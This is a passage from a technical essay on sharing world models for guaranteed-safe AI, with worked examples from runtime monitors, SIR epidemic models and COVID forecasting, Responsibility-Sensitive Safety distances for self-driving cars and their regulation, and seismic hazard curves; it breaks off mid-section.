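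SafeJIT handles failed checks more safely. To generate fast code, it assumes that a variable that has always held a small whole number will continue to do so, and it inserts checks, called guards, where the code depends on this. If a guard fails, the engine discards the fast code and returns to a slower interpreter that doesn't rely on the assumption. By default, it stops producing fast code for a function after eight such failures. The safety proof covers the fast code, the interpreter and the switch between them.

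Ammann describes a similar arrangement for physical systems, with a main controller, a monitor, a backup controller and a certificate for their combined behaviour. The monitor compares incoming measurements with the model and reports any that the model does not allow. On the grid, it could hand control back to the existing scheme if a line carried a current the model had ruled out.

This arrangement requires a backup that works in the conditions that caused the switch, and enough time to use it. SafeJIT's interpreter can take over at any guard because the program waits. Ariane 5 began to break up about two seconds after its units failed. A grid controller may have less time than that after a fault, so its monitor would have to react to early signs of trouble, and would sometimes hand over control when nothing was wrong. A monitor can also compare only those things that both the model and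 the sensors include. During a Spectre attack, a monitor that compared every register and byte of memory with the instruction-set model would detect no mismatch.

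## Epidemic models: reuse across outbreaks and places

A chip is faulty if it departs from its instruction set, but when an outbreak departs from its model, the modellers have to work out which of their assumptions failed. They often have to do this while the people they are modelling read the forecasts and change their plans. Ammann lists epidemiology among the scientific fields that ARIA's tools might eventually serve. Researchers in this and neighbouring fields have already tried several of ARIA's ideas, including a compositional language, a common file format and a large programme for extracting and reusing published models.

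### A model with three groups

The standard starting point divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$), and is known as the SIR model:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I.$$

The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the share of infected people who recover each day. With $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.1$, an infected person stays infectious for ten days on average and infects three others at the start of the outbreak. Infections begin to fall once less than a third of the population is susceptible, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case.

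The model assumes that people mix evenly and that recovery gives permanent immunity. It also combines the biology of the virus and the habits of the population in a single number, $\beta$. Unlike the resistance of a power cable, $\beta$ can change in response to news, because it falls when people decide to stay at home.

### Attaching vaccination and travel

*An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (Libkind, Baas and colleagues, 2022) represents such models as Petri nets, the notation HASH uses for supply chains. Infection is a transition that takes in one susceptible and one infected person and returns two infected people. Software derives the differential equations by assuming that each transition happens at a rate proportional to the product of its inputs. A modeller can therefore add a transition without having to find and edit every equation it affects.

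To add vaccination, they join three small models:

1. An SIR model describes unvaccinated people.
2. A second model of the same shape describes vaccinated people, presumably with lower transmission rates.
3. A cross-exposure model contains the act of vaccination and the infections that pass between the two populations.

A wiring diagram specifies which groups the models have in common. For example, both disease models use the same recovered group.

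Adding travel requires a different operation, called stratification, which makes a copy of the disease model for each place and connects the copies. The modeller labels each transition as an interaction between two people, a change in disease status or a change of place. The software then pairs transitions with the same label from the disease model and the travel model. With two towns, the result has six groups and ten transitions: an infection and a recovery in each town, and movement in both directions for susceptible, infected and recovered people.

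For 50 regions, the same operation produces 150 groups and 7,450 transitions, which would be tedious to write by hand. The software reuses the model's structure, but modelers still need local data for up to 2,450 travel rates, one for each ordered pair of regions, even if infected people travel as much as everyone else.

The labels also work as a type system, which rejects models that break agreed rules. The version for mosquito-borne diseases prevents any transition from turning a person into a mosquito. It also rules out sexual transmission between people, which Libkind and colleagues note may contradict what is known about a particular disease. Zika, for example, spreads both through mosquitoes and through sex. A region that adopted these types for malaria would have to change the type system itself to model Zika fully.

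The composition rule does not catch a poorly chosen component model, as an example in the paper's supplementary notebook shows. The example combines models of infected people, infected mosquitoes and bites, using different versions of the bite model. With a simple linear version, the infection dies out. With the classic Ross-Macdonald version, which accounts for the people and mosquitoes already infected, the infection settles at a steady level. According to the notebook, Ross-Macdonald suits the problem better.

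However, the two versions use very different rates. When few people are infected, each infected mosquito in the Ross-Macdonald version causes 0.165 human infections a day. The code for the linear version divides both this figure and the rate at which people infect mosquitoes by the human population of 2,000. With matching rates, infections in the linear version would grow without limit instead of dying out, so it would still be a poor choice, but for the opposite reason. Both versions fit the wiring diagram because it specifies only which populations the components share, not what their rates mean.

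### What carries over to the next outbreak

The table gives an approximate division of an epidemic model into parts that modellers can keep and parts they have to refit.

| Part | Same disease, new place | New disease, same place |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible, infected and recovered groups | Keep | Check, since immunity may fade or symptoms may come late |
| Recovery rate | Mostly keep | Refit |
| Transmission rate | Refit | Refit |
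| Travel between regions | Keep the scheme, replace the data | Keep both, unless people stop travelling |
| Vaccination | Keep, with local uptake | Refit, or remove if there is no vaccine |
| Share of infections that officials record | Refit | Refit |

The transmission rate may need refitting several times within one outbreak, whenever a new variant spreads or a government closes schools.

Refitting can also go wrong without any obvious sign. Libkind and colleagues fitted their vaccination model to five months of COVID-19 data from the US state of Georgia. They fixed the recovery rate at 1/14 per day, assumed nobody was vaccinated at the start, and used software to estimate the other rates and the starting populations. The estimated initial population differed from the true one by an order of magnitude.

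Under-reporting could cause such an error. If officials record one infection in ten, a model that treats the records as complete can fit them exactly using a population one-tenth the real size. Dividing $S$, $I$, $R$ and $N$ by ten leaves the SIR equations unchanged, so modellers cannot detect the mistake from the infection curve alone. In this case they could compare the estimate with Georgia's actual population, but there is no census of people susceptible to a new variant.

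The paper treats the mismatch as a reason to refine one or more components. The same fitting code then runs on the new model, which saves real work. The paper also uses the fitted parameters to calculate how strongly the course of the epidemic depends on each rate, to show how models can inform policy. During an outbreak, a health department could run the same steps just as easily and base a vaccination policy on a population size that is wrong by a factor of ten.

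### Published models that nobody could rerun

Researchers must be able to run a published model before they can refit it. In *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling* (2021), Krishna Tiwari and colleagues tried to reproduce the published simulation results of 455 models of biological processes from the information in each paper. Most such models describe chemical reactions in cells, but they use the same kind of differential equations as epidemic models.

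They reproduced 51% of the models, and another 12% after correcting errors themselves or with help from the original modellers. They could not reproduce the remaining 37% because of missing parameter values or starting concentrations, inconsistent equations, or some combination of these. Fewer than 30% of the scientists they contacted about the failures replied.

Systems biologists have had a common file format, the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), since the early 2000s. A simulation program can load an SBML file directly, so nobody has to copy equations out of a PDF, and modellers can check one program's results by running the same file in another. This removes transcription errors for models whose creators publish a complete and correct file. But SBML cannot supply a rate that the modeller never reported, and a file with a wrong rate can still be valid SBML.

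Reproducing a result is also a low standard for a world model. It shows that the published equations and numbers produce the published curve, but the curve may still describe the cell or the epidemic badly. Reproducibility matters for guaranteed-safe AI because experts can hardly audit a model if they cannot establish what it is.

### DARPA's attempt to make reuse routine

DARPA tried to automate much of this work in its Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM) programme. In a smaller forerunner, according to DARPA (2021), researchers from the company Galois adapted national epidemic models to local conditions. The adaptation depended on local data about population, geography and behaviour, and it let local planners see which models best estimated the demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators.

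DARPA (2022) announced the ASKEM teams in September 2022. The plan had two 21-month phases, and ExecutiveGov (2022) reported that the first would focus on making expert models more accurate, more timely and easier to maintain. DARPA's programme page, *ASKEM*, lists viral epidemics and space weather as the main test cases. According to the page, existing practice loses the inputs, assumptions and choices behind a model, and the programme will build tools that keep them traceable.

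The main product for users was Terarium, a workbench by the Canadian company Uncharted Software. According to DARPA's *Integrated HMI System*, a user can upload a scientific paper and have the software extract the model, its parameter values and any interventions. The user can then edit the model, stratify it by place or age, fit it to data and compare it with others. AI-generated "model cards" summarise each model's strengths, biases and limits, and could give later users a first draft of its validity conditions. But the software cannot extract a parameter that a paper omits, a limit suggested by the experience of Tiwari's team.

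It is unclear how much time this saved. In *AI and LLM-Assisted Scientific Modeling in Terarium*, published by the developer, Uncharted, Crouch (2024) writes that understanding and extending complex model code takes "weeks at best". That describes the problem but does not measure the improvement. DARPA's pages on ASKEM and Terarium list aims and features but give no evaluation results or measured time savings.

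Terarium's code is still public, but its repository, DARPA's *Terarium*, has been read-only since April 2025. Uncharted's $19.3 million contract was expected to end in January 2026, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA picks Canadian firm for AI-based modelling research project*. Development may have continued elsewhere. Anyone can install the archived version, though the instructions are written for users with an OpenAI account for the AI features. A health department that relied on Terarium would have to maintain it and fix those features whenever a change to OpenAI's service broke them.

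Newer projects have similar aims. *New AI tools power smarter epidemic models and safer futures* (Arizona State University, 2025) describes PanAX, a system that combines data and models from past epidemics so that modellers need not start from scratch. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026) describes a framework that connects AI agents to an existing open-source library of epidemic models. The agent writes a structured description of a scenario, the framework checks it, and tested library code then runs the simulation. The paper compares this arrangement with agents that used the library's Python interface directly, in 50 sessions covering five tasks. If agents no longer write simulation code, a reviewer can concentrate on their choice of model and parameters, which differ between outbreaks.

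### How quickly forecasts go wrong

COVID-19 was an unusually good test of epidemic models because dozens of groups had to publish their predictions before the outcome was known. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts in a common format from more than 90 research groups. Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated 27 models in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2022). Errors in predicted deaths were three to five times larger 20 weeks ahead than one week ahead. Only about two thirds of the models were more accurate than a naive baseline. A combination of many groups' forecasts was the most consistently accurate, so the common format was useful even though the groups did not share a model.

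These are average errors, but a safety bound depends on rare ones. Velma Lopez and colleagues examined forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024). The forecasts included ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed a warning, the ranges contained it less than half the time.

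Lauren Gardner, who created the Johns Hopkins COVID-19 dashboard, gives a similar account in an article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2025). She says the models did well in stable conditions, but modellers were "terrible" at predicting what would happen when variants or policies changed. She had a reason to stress the older models' failures, since she was introducing a new forecasting tool meant to fill this gap. However, the Forecast Hub's records support her claim.

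This is a serious problem for a threshold such as one in ten thousand. Two years of weekly forecasts for 50 states give only 5,200 results, and many are related because the same wave hit several states at once. These were enough to show that a claimed probability of 5% was badly wrong, but they could not confirm a probability of one in ten thousand.

An operator could respond by certifying only the next few weeks and renewing the certificate as data come in. This suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as how many planned operations a hospital schedules, but it works badly for an AI system that orders vaccines, because today's order affects who is protected in six months. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that developers should assume conditions will shift during a long deployment, partly because powerful AI systems will create new situations. For instance, a successful vaccination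 campaign may lead people to resume the contacts they had given up.

### Behaviour as a set of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for human behaviour, which is to list what people might do without assigning probabilities, would avoid false precision here. In the SIR model, the modeller can allow $\beta$ to take any value in a range and to change from day to day for any reason. Since $S/N$ is never more than 1, infections then satisfy

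$$I(t)\le I(0)\,e^{(\beta_{\max}-\gamma)t},$$

where $\beta_{\max}$ is the top of the range. The bound covers people who panic, people who ignore advice and people who react to the AI system's own decisions, provided $\beta$ stays within the range.

In an invented example, an AI system schedules planned operations in three towns and has to leave enough beds for epidemic patients. Each town has 100 such patients today and can free at most 400 beds. The number of patients is proportional to the number of infections, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and almost everybody is still susceptible. The towns differ in how much people's contacts vary, so a model that covers more towns needs a wider range for $\beta$.

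| Range of $\beta$ | Towns covered | Most patients after 2 weeks | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08–0.12 | A | 132 | 175 | 306 |
| 0.08–0.14 | A and B | 175 | 306 | 939 |
| 0.06–0.16 | A, B and C | 232 | 537 | 2,879 |

Town A can certify that it will have enough beds for more than nine weeks using its own model, but for only about three weeks using the model that covers all three towns, even though conditions in town A are the same. After about three weeks, the three-town model's upper bound on the probability of a shortage jumps from 0 to 1, because $\beta$ might stay at 0.16 throughout.

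Raising the top of the range by $\Delta$ multiplies the bound on patients by $e^{\Delta t}$, so making a certificate portable loosens its bound more the longer the certificate has to last. Going from town A's range to the widest one triples the bound at four weeks and multiplies it by more than nine at eight. Over a year, the formula gives a bound larger than the towns' populations.

Modellers can recover some precision by assuming a limit on how fast behaviour changes. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.10 today and can rise by at most 0.01 a week, up to the same maximum of 0.16. The bound at four weeks then falls from 537 patients to 175, so all three towns could use the model for that long. But somebody has to justify the limit, because schools reopen on a single day and a new variant can raise transmission within weeks.

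The range must be justified in the same way. If modellers had chosen one in the summer of 2020 from that year's data, it would probably have been too narrow to include Delta and Omicron, and every certificate that relied on it would have been void. A range wide enough for any plausible variant would have been justified, but certificates based on it would have guaranteed very little. Local data can narrow the range for one town, as they can for one grid, but a new variant may make the town's range wrong within a year, while a line rating measured this year will probably still be right next year.

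### Consistency instead of correctness

Ammann's thesis has a more modest aim for scientific modelling than for controlling machines. In epidemiology, climate science and economics, she wants models that are more formal, easier to combine and easier to audit, and she explicitly does not aim for certified autonomy. She suggests that verification in such fields may have to shift "from correctness to consistency" because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain.

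The thesis does not define consistency, but existing tools suggest what a checker could do. The type system of Libkind and colleagues can ensure that no transition creates or destroys people. Funman, a tool in Terarium, checks a model's outputs against common-sense rules and looks for physically impossible predictions. A checker could also determine whether any parameter values in an agreed range reproduce the recorded cases, or whether two agencies' models contradict each other where they overlap.

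Such checks can show that a model is wrong, but they cannot show that it is true. Suppose immunity to a disease fades after a year. An SIR model with permanent immunity keeps the population constant, never predicts a negative number of patients and may fit the first wave very well. It passes every check, but it predicts no second wave, even though fading immunity could cause one.

A consistent model therefore does not give an operator an upper limit on the probability of harm in the real world, so it cannot show that an AI system meets a threshold of one in ten thousand. It does support conditional claims, which can still help the person who makes the final decision. For example, a health department could collect ten models with different assumptions about immunity and behaviour, and have a verifier show that a plan keeps the number of patients below 400 in all of them. Another region could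 reuse the models with its own data and number of beds. Such a result would protect patients only if at least one model was close enough to the truth, which no consistency check can establish.

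## Automated driving: a common formal model with locally chosen parameters

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem as epidemic modellers, because a car's safety depends on what other people do and nobody can defend exact probabilities for that. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed assuming limits on other drivers' behaviour instead. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and wanted one mathematical model for millions of cars anywhere in the developed world. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), uses the same equations everywhere, and they wanted regulators to help set its parameters.

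"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" questions whether test driving could ever show that a car is safe enough. Human drivers in the US have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. If society wants machines to be a thousand times safer, the target is once in a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles. A car that had fatal accidents at exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one. Any change to its planning software would also restart the count.

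Their objection to simulation applies to shared world models in general, because a model that developers have validated with one AI system may be wrong for the next. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy to within one in a billion. A new policy might have a one in 100 million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not include that confusion, since the old policy never caused it.

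### The minimum following distance

RSS formalises five common-sense rules, such as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. The first rule is not to hit someone from behind, so a car must keep enough distance to stop safely even if the car in front suddenly brakes hard.

Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, and in that time it may still accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$. It then brakes at $a_{\text{rear}}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $a_{\text{front}}$. In an example with both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 1 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², rear braking of at least 4 m/s² and front braking of up to 8 m/s², the calculation goes as follows:

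1. During the response time, the rear car covers $20+\tfrac12\cdot3=21.5$ m and reaches 23 m/s.
2. It then needs $23^2/(2\cdot4)\approx66.1$ m to stop.
3. The front car stops within $20^2/(2\cdot8)=25$ m.
4. The gap at the start must make up the difference, which is $21.5+66.1-25\approx62.6$ m.

The general formula is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right]_+,$$

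where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The equation applies everywhere, but the distance varies a great deal with the values that a region or a developer puts into it.

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 40.6 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 43.2 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 45.0 m |
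| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 87.6 m |

Comparing the two stopping points is enough only if the front car can brake harder than the rear car's guaranteed minimum braking. In that case, once the speeds are equal, the front car slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumes this condition holds, but a region could easily choose values that violate it. Suppose a robotic car that always brakes at 8 m/s² or harder follows a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a safe gap of 4.6 m, but the car needs at least 9.6 m. The gap is smallest after 2.75 seconds, while both vehicles are still moving at 9 m/s. The model's validity conditions should therefore include this one.

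The rest of the proof is by induction. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has to respond as described and either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision. The next dangerous moment therefore also begins from a safe gap. In traffic, the car calculates the highest acceleration that each neighbour allows and stays within the lowest of these limits. The computation stays small only because the definitions never require conflicting actions. If a front car also had to speed up when somebody approached from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

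*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked version of this part of RSS. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that cars following each other do not collide. It then refines the model into Python code in steps that preserve safety, so the proof also covers the compiled code. The proof is close to a reusable certificate, because a region can change a braking limit within the theorem's conditions and get a new following distance without a new proof.

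### What IEEE 2846 fixes and what it leaves open

A model like RSS must assume limits on what other road users will do. In 2022 IEEE, an association of engineers, published a standard on which limits to include. The working group's presentation, *Overview of P2846* (2022), gives the example of a pedestrian beside the road, who could jump in front of a car at any moment, but drivers rely on experience to judge what is "reasonably foreseeable".

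For a set of scenarios, IEEE 2846-2022 defines the minimum assumptions about foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider when they build a safety model. When one car follows another, for example, they must consider how hard the front car might brake. The standard does not set a limit for that braking, such as 6 or 8 m/s², so developers choose the value unless a regulator does. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to find suitable values, update them as a scenario unfolds and validate them by analysing the model's output. According to the IEEE working group's page (*WG*), following the guide does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

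The standard is useful for sharing models even though it sets no parameter values. If two developers list the same assumptions, a regulator can compare their limits line by line and ask why one allows for harder braking than the other. But because developers choose their own values, two cars can both conform to the standard and keep very different distances.

### Is a braking limit a fact or a choice?

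Researchers can measure how hard drivers brake, but the measurements vary, so somebody has to decide how much of the range the braking limit should cover. In the following invented example, a region has measured how often front cars exceed various limits in emergency stops. The other values are the same as in the 62.6 m case.

| Front-car braking limit | Emergency stops that exceed it | Minimum distance |
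|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 1 in 100 | 54.3 m |
| 8 m/s² | 1 in 10,000 | 62.6 m |
| 10 m/s² | 1 in 1,000,000 | 67.6 m |

The values in the middle column are measured, while the choice of row sets the acceptable risk. If a car encounters 20 emergency stops a year, a driver ahead will brake harder than the 8 m/s² limit about once in 500 years. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, that is about 200 times a year. Not all of these cases end in a collision, because the rear car may brake harder than its guaranteed minimum or keep a longer gap.

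Under the model's assumptions, however, the proof gives a collision probability of zero in every row. The remaining risk is that drivers exceed the limit, which the model treats as impossible. An operator who read only the certificate would not learn that somebody had accepted a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Publishing the measured frequencies along with the limit would let another region choose a different row without repeating the measurements.

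Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that a very high limit makes the model's assumptions fail less often but makes the car extremely defensive. They therefore argue that regulators should set reasonable values, which then determine what drivers may assume about each other. They would allow different values for robotic and human drivers, and for wet or icy roads.

The limit also affects who is to blame. RSS is an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. It guarantees that a car will not cause a collision, but not that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. If the limit is 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 9 m/s², a rear car that kept its distance and responded properly has met its obligations under RSS even if it hits the front car. If the limit were 10 m/s², the rear car would have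 been too close. The limit is therefore part of both the world model, as an assumption about drivers, and the harm predicate, which determines which collisions count.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Forcing a gap in traffic may be aggressive in one city but normal in another.

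The rear car's braking value differs from the front car's because the developer is committing to how its own vehicle will brake. Engineers can test how hard the car can brake, which depends on its tyres and the road surface, but the developer still has to choose a value within that range. Committing to 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² shortens the gap by 22 m, but it also means braking harder in front of the vehicle behind.

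### Scenarios with probabilities, and ranked rules

Dalrymple and colleagues use a self-driving car as one example of guaranteed-safe AI. Their world model is a set of scenarios describing the road, the weather, other road users and the rest of the vehicle. They suggest writing these in a probabilistic programming language such as Scenic, which Daniel Fremont and colleagues developed. A short Scenic program might place one car 20 to 60 m behind another and make the front car brake at a random moment. Each run produces one concrete scene for a simulator.

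Scenic complements RSS by describing how often things happen. RSS covers all the ways the front car might brake within its limit, without assigning them probabilities. A Scenic program can make gentle braking common and hard braking rare, and developers need such frequencies to estimate how many accidents a fleet will have. To reuse a program in a new city, developers replace the road map and the local distributions but keep the description of one car following another.

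Fremont and colleagues tested how well such scenarios carry over from a simulator to a real car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They ran Scenic scenarios in simulation and repeated selected cases on a test track in California. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the safe ones were safe there too. The simulation is accurate enough to help engineers choose track tests, but about one in 15 of the cases that looked safe in it were unsafe on the track, far too many to support a bound of one in ten thousand.

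For the specification, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a rulebook, a format that Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each rule assigns every possible behaviour of the car a score for how badly it breaks the rule, and the rulebook ranks the rules by priority. One behaviour is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule.

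Suppose a car is already alongside a cyclist who swerves towards it. The car can stay in its lane and leave 1 m of space, or cross a solid line and leave 1.5 m. One country ranks the cyclist's space above the line, so crossing is better under its rulebook. Another ranks the line higher because the opposite lane is usually busy, so staying is better under its rulebook. Both countries can use the same two rules and the same model of how cars and bicycles move.

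A new ranking can change which behaviour is best, so developers must still reverify the controller. A ranking also sets no limit on the probability of harm. The 2024 paper allows a rule to be a probabilistic bound, which would let a country put its risk threshold in the rulebook. It also calls for a smaller core specification that a backup system can still meet when run-time checks show that the world model no longer applies.

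### A driving model moved from the US to Germany

A car has to detect the vehicle in front before it can keep its distance. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), Yan Wang and colleagues found that detection got much worse when a model trained in one country was used in another. They traced most of the loss to differences in car size, which led detectors to draw boxes of the wrong size. The average car was about 3.9 m long in a dataset from Karlsruhe, Germany, and about 4.8 m long in Waymo's American data.

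In *ST3D* (2021), Jihan Yang and colleagues report the average precision of a detector trained on Waymo's data and tested on the German dataset. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%.

| Detector tested on German data | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on US data, unchanged | 27.5 |
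| Corrected for the average size of German cars | 59.2 |
| Corrected, then trained further on unlabelled German data | 73.4 |
| Trained on labelled German data | 73.5 |

Correcting for the average local car size recovered more than two thirds of the loss. Recovering the rest required local recordings, but the cars in them did not have to be labeled. The two datasets also came from different laser scanners, so geography does not explain the whole gap.

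This supports the idea of a shared model with local parameters, but only for perception. Car sizes are easy to measure and change slowly, while drivers' habits are harder to measure and may change once robotic cars are common. Some researchers have begun to fit RSS to local driving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites one study that calibrates RSS with records of everyday driving.

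### Objections to the distance rule

The formula uses the true speeds and gap, but the car has only its sensors' estimates. If the sensors in the 62.6 m example put the front car's speed at 20 m/s when it is really 18 m/s, the safe distance is 67.4 m, and a car relying on the estimate would be almost 5 m too close. A developer can correct for this by using the lowest front-car speed and the shortest gap consistent with the sensors' known errors. The introduction to RSS's foundations also cites a version of the model that accounts for perceptual uncertainty.

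A margin doesn't help if the sensors miss the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. If each fails in one hour out of about 32,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The researchers estimate that developers could validate this combined failure rate with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. But thick fog can impair a camera and a laser scanner together, so their failures aren't always independent.

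Another objection is that the front car may not behave as assumed. If it hits a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it. RSS's fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The rear car may be able to avoid a crash by swerving if the next lane is free. If it isn't, the rear car may crash without being at fault under RSS, so an operator whose harm predicate includes every injury would need a different certificate.

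The rule can also be too cautious. A gap of 62.6 m at 20 m/s is just over three seconds, while drivers in many countries learn to leave two seconds, or 40 m. If every car is 5 m long and keeps a 62.6 m gap, a lane carries about 1,060 cars an hour, compared with about 1,580 at 40.6 m. Human drivers would also keep moving into the longer gap, and the robotic car would have to fall back each time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a robotic car usually reacts faster than a person and can brake more effectively. With a response time of 0.5 s and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², the distance in the example falls to 23.9 m. This answers the objection on a dry road, but on a wet road the developer may have to return to a lower braking value, which would make the distance long again.

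Regulators may depart far from such a calculation. An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, sets minimum following distances in a table for speeds up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h it requires a gap of 1.6 seconds, or about 27 m, whereas the RSS formula gives 49 m with the values of the first example. Above 60 km/h, the car has to keep whatever minimum distance the country of operation requires.

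### What the rules of 2026 require

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the text as UN Regulation No. 185. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum put identical rules into two international agreements, and a forum official expected them to enter into force in January 2027.

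The rules do not require manufacturers to use RSS or any similar model. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, found that it sets general duties, such as not causing a collision, but no objective and quantitative performance requirements. The analysis also found that manufacturers must describe the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, including geography, road type, weather and traffic. A manufacturer could use an RSS proof as part of its safety case, but it would have to defend the proof's braking limits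 itself.

Under proposed guidance, the comparison with a human driver would depend partly on the country. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says manufacturers should explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, taking national differences into account. They could use a reference-driver model, a behaviour-based approach, or both, and the proposal does not presume that any of these is better. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

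National rules will differ as well. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements than the global text. In the US, the road safety regulator NHTSA asked for comments on the draft in January. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that has signed the relevant agreement decides through its own process what to incorporate. Sidley considers the US almost certain not to write the UN text into its regulations.

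In the EU's regulation for fully automated vehicles, the acceptable level of risk depends on local traffic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended, originally defined unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. For example, a robotic taxi that injured 0.4 people per million kilometres would pass where comparable human drivers injure 0.6 and fail where they injure 0.2, even if nobody in either place had chosen a threshold.

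This matters because countries under one of the two UN agreements accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a car approved in one country in another without further checks. The car could therefore be sold in the second country even if its safety case relied on the first country's braking habits. The EU regulation leaves member states free to regulate how such vehicles operate in traffic, so a member state could still require local evidence before letting them carry passengers.

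## Earthquake hazard models: shared science and different legal thresholds

A braking limit combines a measurement of drivers with a choice about acceptable risk. Earthquake engineers keep measurement and choice further apart. Seismologists estimate how often shaking of each strength occurs at a site, and then building authorities, dam owners and nuclear regulators decide how rare a level of shaking their structures must withstand. They can all start from the same estimate, and many countries have worked this way for decades.

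### From faults to a hazard curve

The engineer Allin Cornell introduced the usual method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, in 1968. It produces a hazard curve for each site, which gives the yearly rate at which shaking exceeds each level. Engineers often measure shaking by the ground's peak acceleration in units of g, the acceleration of a falling object.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a town has a large fault nearby and a zone of smaller earthquakes around it.

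1. Seismologists estimate how often each source produces an earthquake. The fault has one of magnitude 7 every 500 years on average, and the zone has one of magnitude 6 every 50 years.
2. A ground-motion equation, which researchers fit to past recordings, gives the typical shaking in the town: 0.30 g from the fault and 0.08 g from the zone.
3. The equation also gives the spread, because two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake a town very differently. Here, about two thirds of them cause between 0.55 and 1.8 times the typical shaking.
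4. The seismologists pick a level, say 0.4 g. An earthquake on the fault exceeds it with a probability of 32%, and one in the zone with a probability of 0.37%.
5. They multiply each probability by the rate of such earthquakes and add the results. This gives $0.32/500+0.0037/50\approx0.0007$ a year, or about once in 1,400 years.

Repeating the last two steps for other levels gives the whole curve. In general,

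$$\lambda(a)=\sum_i \nu_i\,P(A>a\mid i),$$

where $\nu_i$ is the yearly rate of earthquakes of type $i$, and $P$ is the probability that one of them causes shaking $A$ above the level $a$. A real analysis covers every magnitude and distance that matters. Nothing in the formula refers to the buildings in the town, so the seismologists can finish their work before anyone decides what to build there.

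### One curve and many thresholds

Regulations often state a probability over a building's lifetime instead of a yearly rate. If earthquakes strike independently of each other, the probability $p$ of exceeding a level within $t$ years is

$$p=1-e^{-t/T},$$

where $T$ is the return period, the average time between exceedances. A probability of 10% in 50 years corresponds to a return period of about 475 years, and 2% in 50 years to about 2,475. The 475-year shaking does not arrive on a schedule, and a town could experience it twice in a decade.

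The table gives some thresholds that authorities have chosen, with the shaking each would imply in the invented town.

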